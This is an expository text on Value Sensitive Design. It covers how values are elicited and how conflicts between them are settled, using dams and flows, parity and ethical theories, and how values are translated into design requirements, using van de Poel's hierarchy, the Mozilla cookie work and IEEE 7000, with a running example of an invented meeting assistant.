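Asking others which values are at stake does not guarantee that the people affected will answer. Vesna Poprcova and colleagues (2025), in *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety*, held a workshop about robots that could support people with social anxiety. Participants worked through creative exercises and imagined scenarios, which brought out values including adaptivity, acceptance and efficacy. None of these appears under those names on the founders' list, so a team using only the list might have missed them.

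The participants, however, were academic researchers in mental health. They know the condition well and could discuss it without the distress that a group exercise might cause someone with social anxiety. But their professional interest in whether a treatment works may partly explain why efficacy featured so prominently. A person with social anxiety might care more about whether a flatmate will see the robot. The workshop is a reasonable first step, and the next would be to take its results to people with social anxiety in a form that suits them, such as written stories or individual interviews.

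### Combining a list with open questions

The objection is mainly to using the list first. A team can keep the list's advantages by collecting people's own accounts before anyone consults it. For the invented meeting assistant, the team could proceed as follows.

1. Each member of the team privately writes down the values that he or she expects to find. The team puts these notes aside. They will show later how much the fieldwork changed.
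2. The team asks people in several roles, including some who will never open the assistant, for a short story or a few photographs about a meeting that went well or badly. The request does not mention privacy, accountability or any other value.
3. Interviewers discuss the stories and pictures with the people who made them. They then describe particular features, ask whether each is all right or not all right, and ask why at least twice. No manager is present.
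4. Two members of the team separately group the answers and label each group in the participants' words. "I don't want to be held to a half-formed idea" stays as it is for now. Where the two disagree about a label, they go back to the recording or ask the participant.
5. Only now does the team take out the list of 13. If participants raised a value on the list, the team can borrow the published definition and adjust it. If they raised something that is not on the list, it stays, under their own name for it. If a value on the list did not come up, the team asks about it with a concrete question, such as whether it is all right to store recordings for ten years given the electricity this uses.
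6. The team writes a working definition of two or three sentences for each value and notes whether it came from participants, from the list or from the team. It shows the definitions to some of the participants and to a few people who have not taken part. They may recognise a value without agreeing that it should decide the design, since what people value and what they ought to value can differ.
7. For each value, the team writes down what it expects a feature to do and what would show that it was mistaken. It might predict that people will speak more freely if the assistant deletes the transcript after a day. If a trial shows that they are as guarded as before, the team asks them what they are still afraid of and rewrites the definition before it changes the feature.

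A small team could do this in two or three weeks with a dozen participants. A team with only an afternoon can still ask two people outside the team for a story before it opens the list, then compare the final set of values with its notes from the first step. If they are identical, either the team already knew the office very well or it did not listen to what people said. A third conversation, with someone in a different role, may help it find out which.

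## Settling conflicts between values

Once a team has defined the values at stake, it usually finds that some conflict. Friedman and Hendry describe a newspaper whose new computer system let editors open reporters' files without asking. The editors wanted to know how stories were progressing, while the reporters wanted to keep their drafts private until they were ready. When the reporters found out what the editors could see, some began hiding drafts in files with obscure names.

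The founders of VSD first called such situations design trade-offs, then value conflicts and most recently value tensions. In their view, designers who expect a trade-off tend to look only for designs that sacrifice one value for another, and may miss a design that serves both. For example, a computer network with no wireless or internet connection protects both privacy and security, although people cannot reach their files from elsewhere.

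Trying out a design can also show that a conflict is milder than it looked. Mok and Hyysalo used VSD to plan solar panels for the roof of the Dipoli, a heritage building at Aalto University in Finland. Kozlovski (2022) recounts in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* that they thought preserving the building and modernising it ecologically might "conflict with one another irresolvably". After testing prototypes on the roof, they arrived at a compromise they called "subtle visibility", in which the panels produce substantial energy but largely preserve the roofline.

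People sometimes support the same feature for different reasons. Friedman and Hendry imagine a system that runs a household's dishwasher and water heater when demand for electricity is low. One person in the household may want to save money and another to save energy, and the designer does not have to persuade either to adopt the other's reason. At a firm using the invented meeting assistant, a finance manager might support deleting recordings after a week to cut storage costs, while an employee might support it out of worry about old transcripts.

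If no design seems acceptable, the founders suggest pausing, since better ideas may turn up or circumstances may change. But a company with a launch date can rarely wait long, and some options remain incompatible however long it waits. In either case, the team needs a way to choose.

### Value dams and flows

Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and colleagues presented one in *Value Tensions in Design* (2007). They call a feature or policy a value dam if some stakeholders, even a few, strongly object to it. A value flow is a feature or policy that a large share of stakeholders want because of their values. A team applies the procedure in four steps:

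1. It writes down each option as a feature or policy that people can picture, such as "the system records who searched for what".
2. It asks stakeholders, in a survey or in interviews, whether they like each option and how strongly they object to it.
3. It removes the dams, including any that most people like.
4. It gives priority to the flows among the options that remain.

A few strong objectors therefore outweigh many supporters. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a rule of thumb of roughly 7 to 10 per cent for the share of objectors that makes a dam, but they call the choice of threshold an open research question. For a flow, they specify only "a good percentage".

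The procedure gives objectors this much weight because a few determined opponents can stop a new system from catching on. That makes sense for a tool people are free to ignore, but less sense for the invented meeting assistant, which an employer can switch on even if staff object. For the assistant, the better reason to listen to a few objectors is that it may harm them badly, though neither reason supports a particular percentage.

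### A code-sharing system and its less successful counterpart

Miller's team used the procedure to design CodeCOOP, a system for programmers at a large software company to share code and answer each other's questions. Such systems often fail. Jonathan Grudin observed in 1988 that they require a lot of work from the few people who contribute, while everyone else gets most of the benefit. Programmers may also avoid using them if a silly question could damage their reputation, or if the company records what they look up.

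The team considered management policies, such as taking contributions into account in performance reviews, along with technical features. When it surveyed stakeholders, it found a conflict between privacy and awareness, which here meant knowing what happened to shared code. According to Kozlovski, logging users' searches and queries was a dam. Reports on how often people used a contribution were a flow, and so were users' rankings of posts. The team decided to record how often people used each piece of code and to let them rank the content, but not to log who searched or asked.

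Besides the survey results, this design required someone to notice that the system could count uses without naming the people who searched. If the questionnaire had offered "logging" as a single option, the team would have had to keep all of it or none.

The unit for which the team built CodeCOOP adopted it, and management then decided to release it throughout an organisation of more than 30,000 software engineers. This is good evidence that people were willing to use the system. It is weaker evidence that dams and flows helped, because the team had also designed the system around contributors' needs and dealt with their incentives, and either could explain the result.

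In 2009 Janet Davis compared CodeCOOP with BlueReach, another system for sharing knowledge within an organisation. The designers of BlueReach worked in the tradition of persuasive technology, which aims to change people's behaviour. They treated reputation purely as an incentive, assuming that employees would share useful information to look good. Before building CodeCOOP, Miller's team also asked how it might harm someone's reputation. Researchers learned only after BlueReach's disappointing launch that employees had avoided it partly because they were afraid of looking bad.

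Davis's comparison clearly illustrates a problem that an early survey can catch. But it covers only two systems, which probably differed in many other ways, and Davis trained at the founders' laboratory. BlueReach's designers might also have discovered the problem by talking to a few employees, without using VSD.

### Security for implanted heart devices

Tamara Denning and colleagues (2010) dealt with a conflict that could be a matter of life and death. A pacemaker with a wireless connection has to keep out attackers but let in a doctor during an emergency, perhaps at a hospital where nobody knows the patient. The researchers showed patients with heart devices physical mock-ups of possible security systems, eight in all. Friedman and colleagues describe several of them:

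- a medical alert bracelet with the device's password on it;
- a tattoo of the password as a barcode;
- the same tattoo in ink that is visible only under ultraviolet light;
- an electronic security wristband.

The researchers kept the mock-ups rough to suggest that the designs could still change. They then used dams and flows to eliminate the approaches that patients found objectionable. Without meeting a patient, security engineers could have worked out how well each system keeps out attackers, but not how a patient would feel about a tattooed password or a bracelet that reveals a heart condition to strangers.

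The usual threshold means very little in small interview studies. In a group of 12, one person is 8 per cent, so a single strong objection would remove an option if the threshold were 7 per cent but not if it were 10 per cent. The researchers will learn more from that person's reasons than from the percentage.

An objection to a medical device is also not always a reason to stop offering it. A company's staff have to share one code repository, but one patient could wear a bracelet and another a wristband. A patient who hates the idea of a tattoo has a good reason to refuse one, but a weaker reason to stop other patients from choosing it. The drawback of offering a choice is that emergency staff would have to know what to look for on each patient.

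Alexei Czeskis and colleagues also used dams and flows in their study of apps for monitoring teenagers. But few teams seem to use any explicit procedure. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI systems. These studies often aimed to resolve conflicts between values but rarely used a specific method. In one exception, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked participants to evaluate values and used the answers to rank them.

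### An invented survey of 200 employees

Suppose the makers of the hypothetical meeting assistant survey 200 randomly chosen employees of a very large firm about four options. The fourth column of the table shows the likely share of all employees who strongly object to each option, allowing for sampling error.

| Option | In favour | Strongly opposed | Likely share of all staff strongly opposed | Result |
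|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording every meeting | 62% | 14% | 9% to 19% | Dam |
| Summaries for attendees only | 71% | 3% | 1% to 5% | Flow |
| Speaking-time scores for managers | 35% | 41% | 34% to 48% | Dam |
| Search across past meetings | 66% | 8% | 4% to 12% | Depends on the threshold |

Recording every meeting would win a simple vote, since 124 of the 200 employees are in favour, but under dams and flows the team removes it because 28 employees strongly object. Under either method, speaking-time scores would fail and summaries for attendees only would pass.

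Searching past meetings is harder to classify. Two-thirds of the employees like the idea, but 16 employees (8 per cent) strongly oppose it. If the team sets the threshold at 7 per cent (14 people), search is a dam. If it sets the threshold at 10 per cent (20 people), search is a flow and the second most popular option on the list. Both thresholds are within the usual rule of thumb.

Sampling error makes the result even less certain. For a random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the sample that gave a particular answer and n is the sample size. With p = 0.08 and n = 200, the margin is 0.038, or about 4 percentage points. The true share of strong objectors could be anywhere from about 4 to 12 per cent, which includes the range from 7 to 10. To reduce the margin to one point, the team would have to survey about 2,800 people, and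 it would still have to pick a threshold.

The team would do better to find out what the objectors dislike. Perhaps most don't mind if a colleague looks up a decision, but don't want a manager to search for everything they have ever said. The team could then let people search confirmed decisions but not search by speaker, dividing the option as the designers of CodeCOOP did. It would have to ask employees about the new version, since the earlier figures apply only to the old one.

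Asking about each option separately can also produce answers that the team cannot satisfy together. An employee might want a summary of every meeting but strongly oppose recording any, even though the assistant has to record a meeting, at least briefly, to summarise it. The survey should also include the option of having no assistant at all. A deaf employee who relies on live captions might object to that as strongly as a colleague objects to recording. Without that option, the team would learn about the harm done by adding features but not by removing them.

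### When the objectors all belong to one group

Suppose the 16 people who oppose search are all among the 20 employees in the sample whose accents the software handles badly. Then 80 per cent of this group strongly object. They have good reason to object, because a search could turn up remarks they never made. The team would still approve the feature under a threshold of 10 per cent for the staff as a whole.

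Some groups are too small ever to reach the threshold. If four of the 200 employees are deaf, and all four strongly oppose a plan to drop the captions, they make up only 2 per cent of the sample. The survey covers only employees, so it excludes customers discussed in the meetings.

The team should therefore calculate the percentages separately for each role on its stakeholder list, and consult people outside the firm in some other way. But it cannot apply the same threshold to every group, because one objector in a group of five is 20 per cent. If the team divides the staff into enough small groups, almost every option will be a dam for one of them.

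A distinct group can also object for bad reasons. Suppose the 16 objectors are managers who don't want their staff to look up the managers' broken promises. The percentage is the same as before, but their objection is closer to an argument for the feature. The team has to judge the objectors' reasons to treat these managers differently from the employees with accents, and the dams and flows method has no step for that.

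### Whether opinions can show what is right

Several philosophers see a similar gap in VSD as a whole. Anders Albrechtslund argued in 2007 that the method leaves unclear "what values and which theories" it includes. Albrechtslund thought that without a commitment to an ethical theory, VSD is a neutral tool that people could use to support harmful values, such as those of Nazism.

In a less extreme case, a firm that wants to identify union organisers could name loyalty as its central value, interview its managers about it, and build a search function that finds everyone who has complained about pay. Friedman and Hendry accept that people can use VSD for good or for harm but deny that it is neutral. If the firm followed the method honestly, it would have to list the organisers among the people it harms, but it would not have to abandon the search function.

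In *What Values in Design?*, Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that VSD gives designers no way to distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". For example, one employee may oppose the assistant because it misquotes people and another because its notification sound is irritating, yet both would tick "strongly oppose" in a survey.

Manders-Huits also warned that VSD's mix of conceptual and empirical work risks deriving an "ought" from an "is". The finding that 71 per cent of employees want summaries implies that the firm ought to provide them only if one adds a moral premise, such as "a firm ought to give its employees what most of them want". No survey of employees can establish that premise. Writers on VSD call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, though the philosopher G. E. Moore, who introduced the term in 1903, was more concerned with attempts to define goodness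 as a natural property, such as pleasure.

The founders were aware of the problem. Friedman and Hendry reprint a 2006 warning that facts do not logically entail values. However, the same passage describes values as depending substantively on people's interests and desires. Surveys measure these interests and desires, but the founders did not explain how a designer should get from what people want to what the design ought to do.

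Friedman and Kahn had offered part of an answer in 2003. They distinguished values that involve obligations, such as not deceiving people, from values such as friendliness, which make someone a better person but are not a duty. This implies that designers must attend to obligations, while attending to the other values is optional. The team could use this distinction to give the problem of misquotation priority over the notification sound. It would not help if two obligations conflicted, such as a duty to protect speakers from an inaccurate transcript and a duty to give a deaf colleague a full one.

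In *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments*, Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren joined Manders-Huits in urging designers to combine VSD with an ethical theory. Huldtgren had been a visiting scholar at the founders' laboratory, so this was partly criticism from within. Jacobs (2020) summarises the problems they found in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*. VSD obscures its practitioners' own voice and so claims unearned moral authority. It also relies on stakeholders' values whether or not they ought to hold them, and it provides no justification for trading some of one value for more of another.

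Surveys are still useful despite these criticisms. A strong objection often reveals a harm that designers have overlooked. A team can also state the missing premise, for instance that nobody should impose a feature on people who strongly reject it unless others need it badly. The team can then draw a valid conclusion from the premise and the survey results, and anyone who rejects the premise can see what to argue about.

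### Care ethics and discourse ethics

Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred version of VSD, for health-care robots, includes a moral theory in which good care has four elements: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. According to Kozlovski, van Wynsberghe also asks designers to consider the setting, the people involved, the task (such as lifting or feeding) and whether the robot assists a carer or replaces one.

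Suppose a hospital is considering a robot that lifts patients out of bed. The robot may lift them more safely than a tired nurse would, which is a gain in competence. But if the nurse no longer comes to the bedside, staff may not notice when a patient is in pain, which is a loss of attentiveness. A designer who knows the four elements will look for that loss even if no patient mentions it in an interview.

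Kozlovski objects that the four elements can conflict, as they do here, and that van Wynsberghe's theory does not rank them. A hospital might avoid the conflict by having the nurse operate the robot from the bedside, but that would save less of the nurse's time. Care ethics is a natural choice where one person depends on another, but a less obvious one for software that records a sales meeting.

Fahri Yetim thought VSD lacked ways for stakeholders to reflect together on their values and the conflicts between them. His remedy was discourse ethics, which provides a way to test decisions, by whether everyone affected could accept them in open discussion, rather than a set of values. Yetim had designed a tool called Discoursium to structure this reflection. The tool addresses whether contributions to a discussion are comprehensible, relevant, valid and rational.

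Discussion can separate objections that look identical in a survey. The managers who oppose searching past meetings would have to give a reason in front of their staff, who could not accept "you might find out what I promised". But colleagues could accept "the transcript puts words in my mouth", even if they would like to use the feature themselves.

Open discussion is difficult to arrange in an office. Junior employees may not dare to contradict a manager, fluent speakers have an advantage, and customers are absent. A discussion may also end without agreement, leaving the designers to decide. Under discourse ethics, that decision would lack legitimacy, but the team still has to release something or cancel the product.

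### Capabilities

Jacobs combines VSD with Martha Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach and calls the result capability-sensitive design. Nussbaum holds that everyone is entitled to ten central capabilities. They include bodily health, the use of one's senses and imagination, respectful relationships with others, play, and control over one's political and material environment. A designer can therefore ask whether a product expands or reduces people's capabilities, as well as whether people like it.

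The answer can differ from person to person. Jacobs gives the example of a woman who buys a fitness tracker. She is healthy enough to run and has broad pavements and a park nearby, but it is unsafe for women in her neighbourhood to go out alone, so the tracker does little for her health even though it works perfectly. Capability theorists use the term "conversion factors" for the circumstances that determine what a person can do with a resource. These factors matter for the invented assistant too, since a transcript that helps one speaker may misrepresent another whose accent the software cannot handle.

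This approach gives a team a reason to protect very small groups. The four deaf employees in the survey make up only 2 per cent, but without captions they would lose the ability to take part in meetings on respectful terms, and they are entitled to that ability however few they are. Jacobs adds two principles, that designers should respect human diversity and that they should reduce injustice, including structural injustice.

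Critics call Nussbaum's list paternalistic because a philosopher drew it up without involving the people it applies to. Jacobs replies that the list is abstract and open to revision, so designers and stakeholders can work out together what each capability means in a given case. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, for example, used the list as a basis for interviews and then changed it in response. Revising the list this way makes it less paternalistic but gives some authority back to the opinions the theory was supposed to check. Jacobs follows the philosopher Rutger Claassen, who thinks investigators should learn from such interviews but remain free to conclude that a widely held belief is wrong.

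Alessandra Cenci and Dylan Cawthorne prefer a procedural version of VSD that is based on Amartya Sen's work and does not require a substantive theory like Nussbaum's. Jacobs leaves the comparison with their version to later work.

The ten capabilities are unranked, and they can conflict with each other as van Wynsberghe's four elements of care can. A team can use the list to explain why misquotation matters more than a notification sound, but the list alone is not enough to decide how long to keep a transcript that helps one employee follow a meeting and makes another afraid to speak.

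### Options that are on a par

Kozlovski thinks such conflicts remain because some values cannot be measured on a common scale. In one of his examples, a nuclear reactor scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, while another scores 3 for security and 9 for sustainability. Points on one scale cannot be converted into points on the other. If a security score of 3 is unacceptable, the choice is easy. Otherwise, perhaps neither reactor is better overall.

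When neither of two options is better than the other, they are not necessarily equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly lower price, would make it the better choice. In many hard choices it does not, and philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement argument. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She calls it parity and describes such options as "on a par".

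Tossing a coin is reasonable when two options are equal, but Chang argues that when they are on a par, people can create a new reason by committing to one. Promises work in a similar way, since someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch then has a reason to turn up. In Kozlovski's example, a society could choose the more sustainable reactor by committing itself to a green identity. Such a commitment counts only when the other reasons don't settle the choice, so it cannot justify an option they have already ruled out.

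On this account, opinion surveys have a limited but legitimate use. Kozlovski worries that designers who use dams and flows will mistake what stakeholders prefer for what the designers ought to do. But if the options are on a par, all of them are acceptable, and designers can use a survey to find out which one the group is committed to. The makers of the invented assistant might first exclude speaking-time scores as unfair, whatever the survey found. If they still had to choose between deleting transcripts at once and keeping them for a day so that people can check them, they could let the employees decide.

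The people affected by a choice should generally be the ones who make the commitment. Kozlovski discusses a social media feed that could show users either a wide range of opinions or mostly opinions like their own. The choice might belong to the company, to each user, or to the public and its government, depending on how far the effects reach. By the same reasoning, an employer should not decide alone how long to keep its employees' words.

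Philosophers disagree about whether parity exists, and Kozlovski assumes that it does. A team also needs to be able to recognise parity. Two options may look as if they are on a par only because nobody has investigated them well enough. Kozlovski distinguishes such cases from true parity but offers no test that a team could apply before a deadline. A company that already favours one option would have an incentive to stop investigating early and declare a commitment.

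### Why the founders adopt no single theory

The founders leave the choice of theory to each project because they do not expect philosophers to agree soon. Friedman and Hendry note that some theories of justice aim to maximise welfare, others to respect freedom or promote virtue, and that some traditions outside the West give priority to harmony or community. Each view can lead to different laws and technology, and the technology keeps changing during the debate. Some philosophers hope that practical design work will produce new insights into these old disputes.

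The founders are right that making an ethical theory compulsory would not end the argument. Critics have proposed several, and a designer who follows van Wynsberghe or Jacobs will still meet conflicts that the theory does not resolve. Requiring a theory would also put off people who reject it. Donia and Shaw rate an approach's moral direction as "strong" only if it names particular values or theories in pursuit of a social goal, and an engineer who does not share that goal has little reason to use the approach.

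But the critics are right that a team still takes a moral position when it doesn't commit to a moral theory. If the makers of the assistant set the threshold for a dam at 10 per cent of all staff, they accept that a feature most people find convenient can go ahead even if it seriously harms one employee in twenty. They may never have discussed this, and some of them might reject it if they did.

Friedman and Hendry expect work on value tensions to lead designers to make their ethical commitments explicit. The best time to do so is before the survey. The assistant's makers could write down which harms they will not impose on anyone, however popular the feature, what threshold they will use and for which groups, and which questions they will leave to a vote. If they choose the threshold after learning that 8 per cent of employees object to searching past meetings, those employees will have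 good reason to suspect that the team picked the number to get the answer it wanted.

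## Turning values into design requirements

Once a team has named its values and dealt with the conflicts between them, it has to translate them into requirements that an engineer can build and a tester can check. For example, "respect for employees' privacy" has to become something closer to "the server deletes each recording within 24 hours". A value can get lost in this translation without anyone noticing.

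### The value hierarchy

In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), Ibo van de Poel, professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed a diagram with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. Norms state what a design should achieve or avoid in a particular setting. Design requirements are the properties that an engineer can build and measure.

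Van de Poel's example is housing for laying hens. The summary *Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023) recounts that the first designers of battery cages aimed at economic efficiency, which they expressed in requirements such as the number of eggs per hen. When animal welfare became a public concern, regulators had to find out what it meant for a hen. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, supplied the norms: enough living space, a nest to lay in, freedom to scratch and take dust baths, and a perch to rest on. Governments then turned these norms into requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) gives the figures for living space from one of van de Poel's lectures: at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least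 65 per cent of the area.

Van de Poel calls the move down the hierarchy specification. It adds detail that fits the setting, so it requires knowledge of the setting. A philosopher can analyse the concept of welfare unaided but needs an ethologist to learn that hens take dust baths. To move up, a team asks what each requirement is for. The floor area is for the sake of living space, which is for the sake of welfare. This relation holds in one direction only. The team stops asking when it reaches something that people value for its own sake.

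No step from a value down to a design requirement is a deduction. From 1988, European rules required 450 square centimetres per hen in new cages, less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, but nobody can derive that figure from the idea of enough space. According to a comparison of current standards by the British animal charity RSPCA, the legal minimum in the United Kingdom is 750 square centimetres for a caged hen, of which 600 are usable, while a limit of nine birds per square metre allows about 1,111 square centimetres for each hen outside cages. The same norm has thus produced three different numbers. A cage could pass a test set at any of them, and the importance of animal welfare does not make the chosen number right.

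A team can still check a translation by asking whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the norms together are enough. For the requirements, Van de Poel asks in the lecture slides *Design for values* whether meeting them would count as respecting the value. In the slides' hierarchy for fuels made from crops, one requirement is that the crop must be inedible. This is meant to keep food prices from rising, for the sake of justice between people alive today. But an inedible crop can take over land where farmers used to grow food, so the hierarchy also requires that the fuel not compete for agricultural land.

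According to the Delft institute's post, the diagram lacks a level for deciding what the value means. That decision has to come before the norms, because a different idea of animal welfare might lead to different norms. Van de Poel discusses it at length but leaves it out of the diagram, so a busy team is likely to overlook it. At the lecture, someone also asked whether a designer who cares about animals should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that the approach does not cover it. A team that wants to ask whether to build the product must do so before it draws the diagram.

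### Two translations of privacy

The handbook chapter *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) distinguishes three conceptions of privacy. If privacy means that others do not know things about people, the makers of a health app would collect as little data as possible. If it means that people control what they share and with whom, the makers would build an interface for giving and revising permission. The third conception is Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which means that information travels only in ways that suit the setting. Most people are content for their doctor, but not their employer, to have their medical data, for example. Under this conception, the makers would work out rules for the flow of data beforehand and build them into the app.

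Secrecy is a poor fit for the hypothetical meeting assistant because its purpose is to pass on what people said. Its makers might compare the other two conceptions instead.

| | Privacy as control | Privacy as contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The assistant keeps nobody's words without that person's agreement | Words stay among the people whom the speaker could expect to hear them |
| First requirement | Recording starts only after everyone present has pressed "agree" | Only people who attended a meeting can open its transcript |
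| Second requirement | Speakers can delete their own words for 30 days | The assistant blocks forwarding from one-to-one meetings |
| Test | One person declines in each of 20 trial meetings, and the server receives no sound | A tester with a manager's account tries to open 20 transcripts of meetings the manager missed, and every attempt fails |
| Gap | An employee may agree because her manager is watching | An attendee who wants no record at all cannot prevent one |

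Engineers could build to the requirements in either column, and the two products would behave differently. A manager might ask an employee for permission to send another department the transcript of their conversation about her sick leave. If she agrees, the first product sends it and the second blocks it. The second would also stop her from sharing the transcript of a project meeting with a colleague who was ill that day, even if everyone who spoke had agreed to let him read it.

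Designers use judgment at every step from a value down to a design requirement. The idea of control gives them no reason to choose 30 days over 20. Treating a pressed button as agreement is a bigger assumption, and it is doubtful whenever the person who wants the recording also writes the performance reviews. If junior staff have said in interviews that they could not refuse a manager, the team has a reason to prefer the second column.

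Later engineers will see only the finished requirement unless the team writes the judgment down. An entry in the invented team's record might read:

- **Requirement:** only people who attended a meeting can open its transcript.
- **For the sake of:** keeping words among the people whom the speaker could expect to hear them.
- **Rejected alternative:** asking each speaker to approve each new reader.
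- **Reason:** five of the eight junior employees interviewed said they would approve anything a manager asked for.
- **Decided by:** the product lead and two engineers, after showing the draft to three of those employees.
- **Reopen if:** people who missed meetings start asking attendees for copies.

Van de Poel also suggests using hierarchies to find where people disagree. If the personnel department and the staff both accept that speakers should be able to delete their words, and differ only over the number of days, they can negotiate about days without arguing over privacy again. Translating the values into different requirements can sometimes remove a conflict between two values, although Van de Poel warns that a team may relax a value too far in the process.

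### Informed consent in web browsers

The browser project that began in 1999 turned a value into working features more than a decade before van de Poel published the diagram. The value was informed consent, and its five criteria (disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement) served as norms. Friedman and colleagues defined them in a 2003 draft precisely enough to evaluate a browser against them. For instance, a browser could disclose everything and still fail on comprehension if users misinterpreted the information. Competence is harder to apply, because a browser can do little to check a person's mental, emotional and physical capabilities.

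#### The audit

The researchers applied the criteria to existing products before designing anything. In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten listed six problems that remained in Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer after five years of improvements, and proposed remedies.

The browsers of 1999 accepted every cookie by default and didn't describe likely harms and benefits. They also failed in less obvious ways. Internet Explorer users who wanted no cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, had to decline them one at a time. Neither browser told users when a site wanted to use a cookie or what the cookie was for. This is a failure of disclosure even if the browser announces when a site stores the cookie, because people can hardly evaluate a cookie without knowing what it will do.

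This kind of audit takes little effort because the team can use an earlier release or a competitor's product. It also gives the engineers specific faults to fix, which a general requirement such as "support informed consent" does not.

#### The features

The team built three mechanisms for Mozilla. The coloured sidebar and the on-demand information about cookies serve disclosure, and the on-demand controls serve agreement, both of which are higher in the hierarchy.

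Friedman and colleagues use the obvious alternative, a browser that stops and asks about each cookie, as an example of a design that supports an ethical value but is largely unusable because it is such a nuisance. The trials with users showed that the nuisance also damages consent itself. They led the team to add minimal distraction as a sixth criterion, so work on the requirements changed the norms.

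*Some Conclusions from Our Work*, a lecture slide from the project, says that some faults were difficult or no longer possible to fix because the changes had to be made outside the browser. For instance, a browser cannot tell users what a cookie is for if the website does not supply that information. The founders describe the project as a proof of concept. It showed that engineers could build support for informed consent into ordinary internet software, but trials of a prototype cannot show how many people would use the sidebar at home.

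#### Consent banners

A product can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose, as cookie banners show. Websites now ask for consent far more often than they did in 2000, largely because of privacy laws. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran a field experiment that randomly assigned people different versions of a cookie banner. People accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banner did not steer them, but they shifted strongly towards the options that were easier to reach when the researchers put others behind extra clicks.

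A site with such a cookie banner meets the requirement "ask visitors before setting cookies". But if one extra click changes a visitor's answer, that answer is weak evidence of what the visitor wants. An auditor using the Mozilla team's criteria would also ask whether the choice was voluntary and how much the banner distracted people.

### What projects report about their methods

Few project teams have described their steps as fully as the browser team. For *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) searched four academic libraries and the founders' website for work from 1996 to 2016. They could read 219 of the 229 publications they found. Of these, 106 carried out none of VSD's three investigations, 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed individual techniques and 11 proposed extensions to the method. That left 17 projects that had used all three investigations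 to develop a technology.

| What the project reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A specific or repeatable method for identifying stakeholders | 3 |
| Possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Empirical methods that others could repeat | 11 |
| Technical features to address the values | 17 |
| The possibility of conflicts between values | 7 |
| A structured method for dealing with conflicts | 1 |
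| Moving back and forth between investigations | 4 |

All 17 projects translated values into features, but 11 of them did so by matching values with existing features, such as encryption for security, and relied mainly on the researchers' own knowledge. Winkler and Spiekermann could not tell how any of the projects had arrived at its definitions of values. Readers therefore often cannot tell why a team thought its chosen feature would serve the value.

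The four projects that reported repeating steps were the browser work, the code-sharing system CodeCOOP, a transit aid for blind and deaf-blind passengers, and a study of what motivates contributors to Wikipedia. Batya Friedman or Alan Borning co-wrote the papers on the first three, and on six of the 13 projects that reported no repetition. Of the eight projects without either of them, only the Wikipedia study reported any. The numbers are small, but they suggest that repeating steps had not spread far beyond the people who invented the method.

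The review's counts rely on what authors reported, so they may miss a false start or a second round of interviews that a team left out for lack of space. The review covers academic publications, so it provides little evidence about companies. Its table assigns each investigation a single place in the order, which fits some projects poorly. The table lists the browser work as conceptual, then empirical, then technical, but the founders describe an analysis of consent, an audit of existing browsers, and then a redesign with user trials along the way.

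Winkler and Spiekermann selected projects that had done technical work, so their 17 cases cannot show how often researchers skip it. In a 2023 systematic review, Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen asked what had happened to VSD's technical investigations, examining theoretical and applied studies that discuss or conduct them. Cociancig and Heuer, who found a repeated step reported in only one of 37 AI projects, cite both earlier reviews as evidence that VSD researchers frequently neglect technical work. Gerdes and Frandsen also depended on what authors chose to report. Because they looked for studies that at least mention technical investigations, their sample is better suited to showing how researchers handle this work than to measuring how many never attempt it.

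Without technical work, a project may end with a careful account of what privacy means to nurses or bus drivers, but leave someone who may not have met them to work out what to build.

### The IEEE 7000 standard

Sarah Spiekermann, one of the two reviewers, has also helped to develop a more prescriptive alternative. Her 2015 book on ethical design was the starting point for IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE spent five years preparing and published in 2021. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Value-based engineering, the method for putting the standard into practice, has three stages:

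1. **Explore the concept and its context.** The organisation describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. It considers whether the system is legally, socially and ethically feasible, and how much control it will have over outside partners.
2. **Explore the values.** The team looks for harms and benefits, as a utilitarian would. It then considers what the system might do to people's character, which duties it might breach, and what the local culture would add. It groups the answers into clusters, one for each value, and ranks the clusters.
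3. **Derive requirements.** For each important cluster, the team writes ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational. It then analyses what could prevent the system from meeting them, with a threat analysis if the risk is low and a fuller impact assessment if it is high. The results become system requirements.

When the makers of the invented assistant consider character, they might notice that people who are recorded every day could become less candid. Candour would then head a cluster, and its ethical value requirement would be that employees can think aloud without lasting consequences. One threat is a manager who exports a year of transcripts before an appraisal. The team could respond with a system requirement that users can export only confirmed decisions, and an organisational requirement that the employer keeps transcripts out of appraisals. If each entry refers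 to the one above it, an engineer who wants to remove the export limit can trace it back to candour and see what the change would put at risk.

The organisational requirement matters because software cannot stop a manager from remembering what someone said. VSD encourages teams to design policies along with technology, but it has no standard form for recording those policies.

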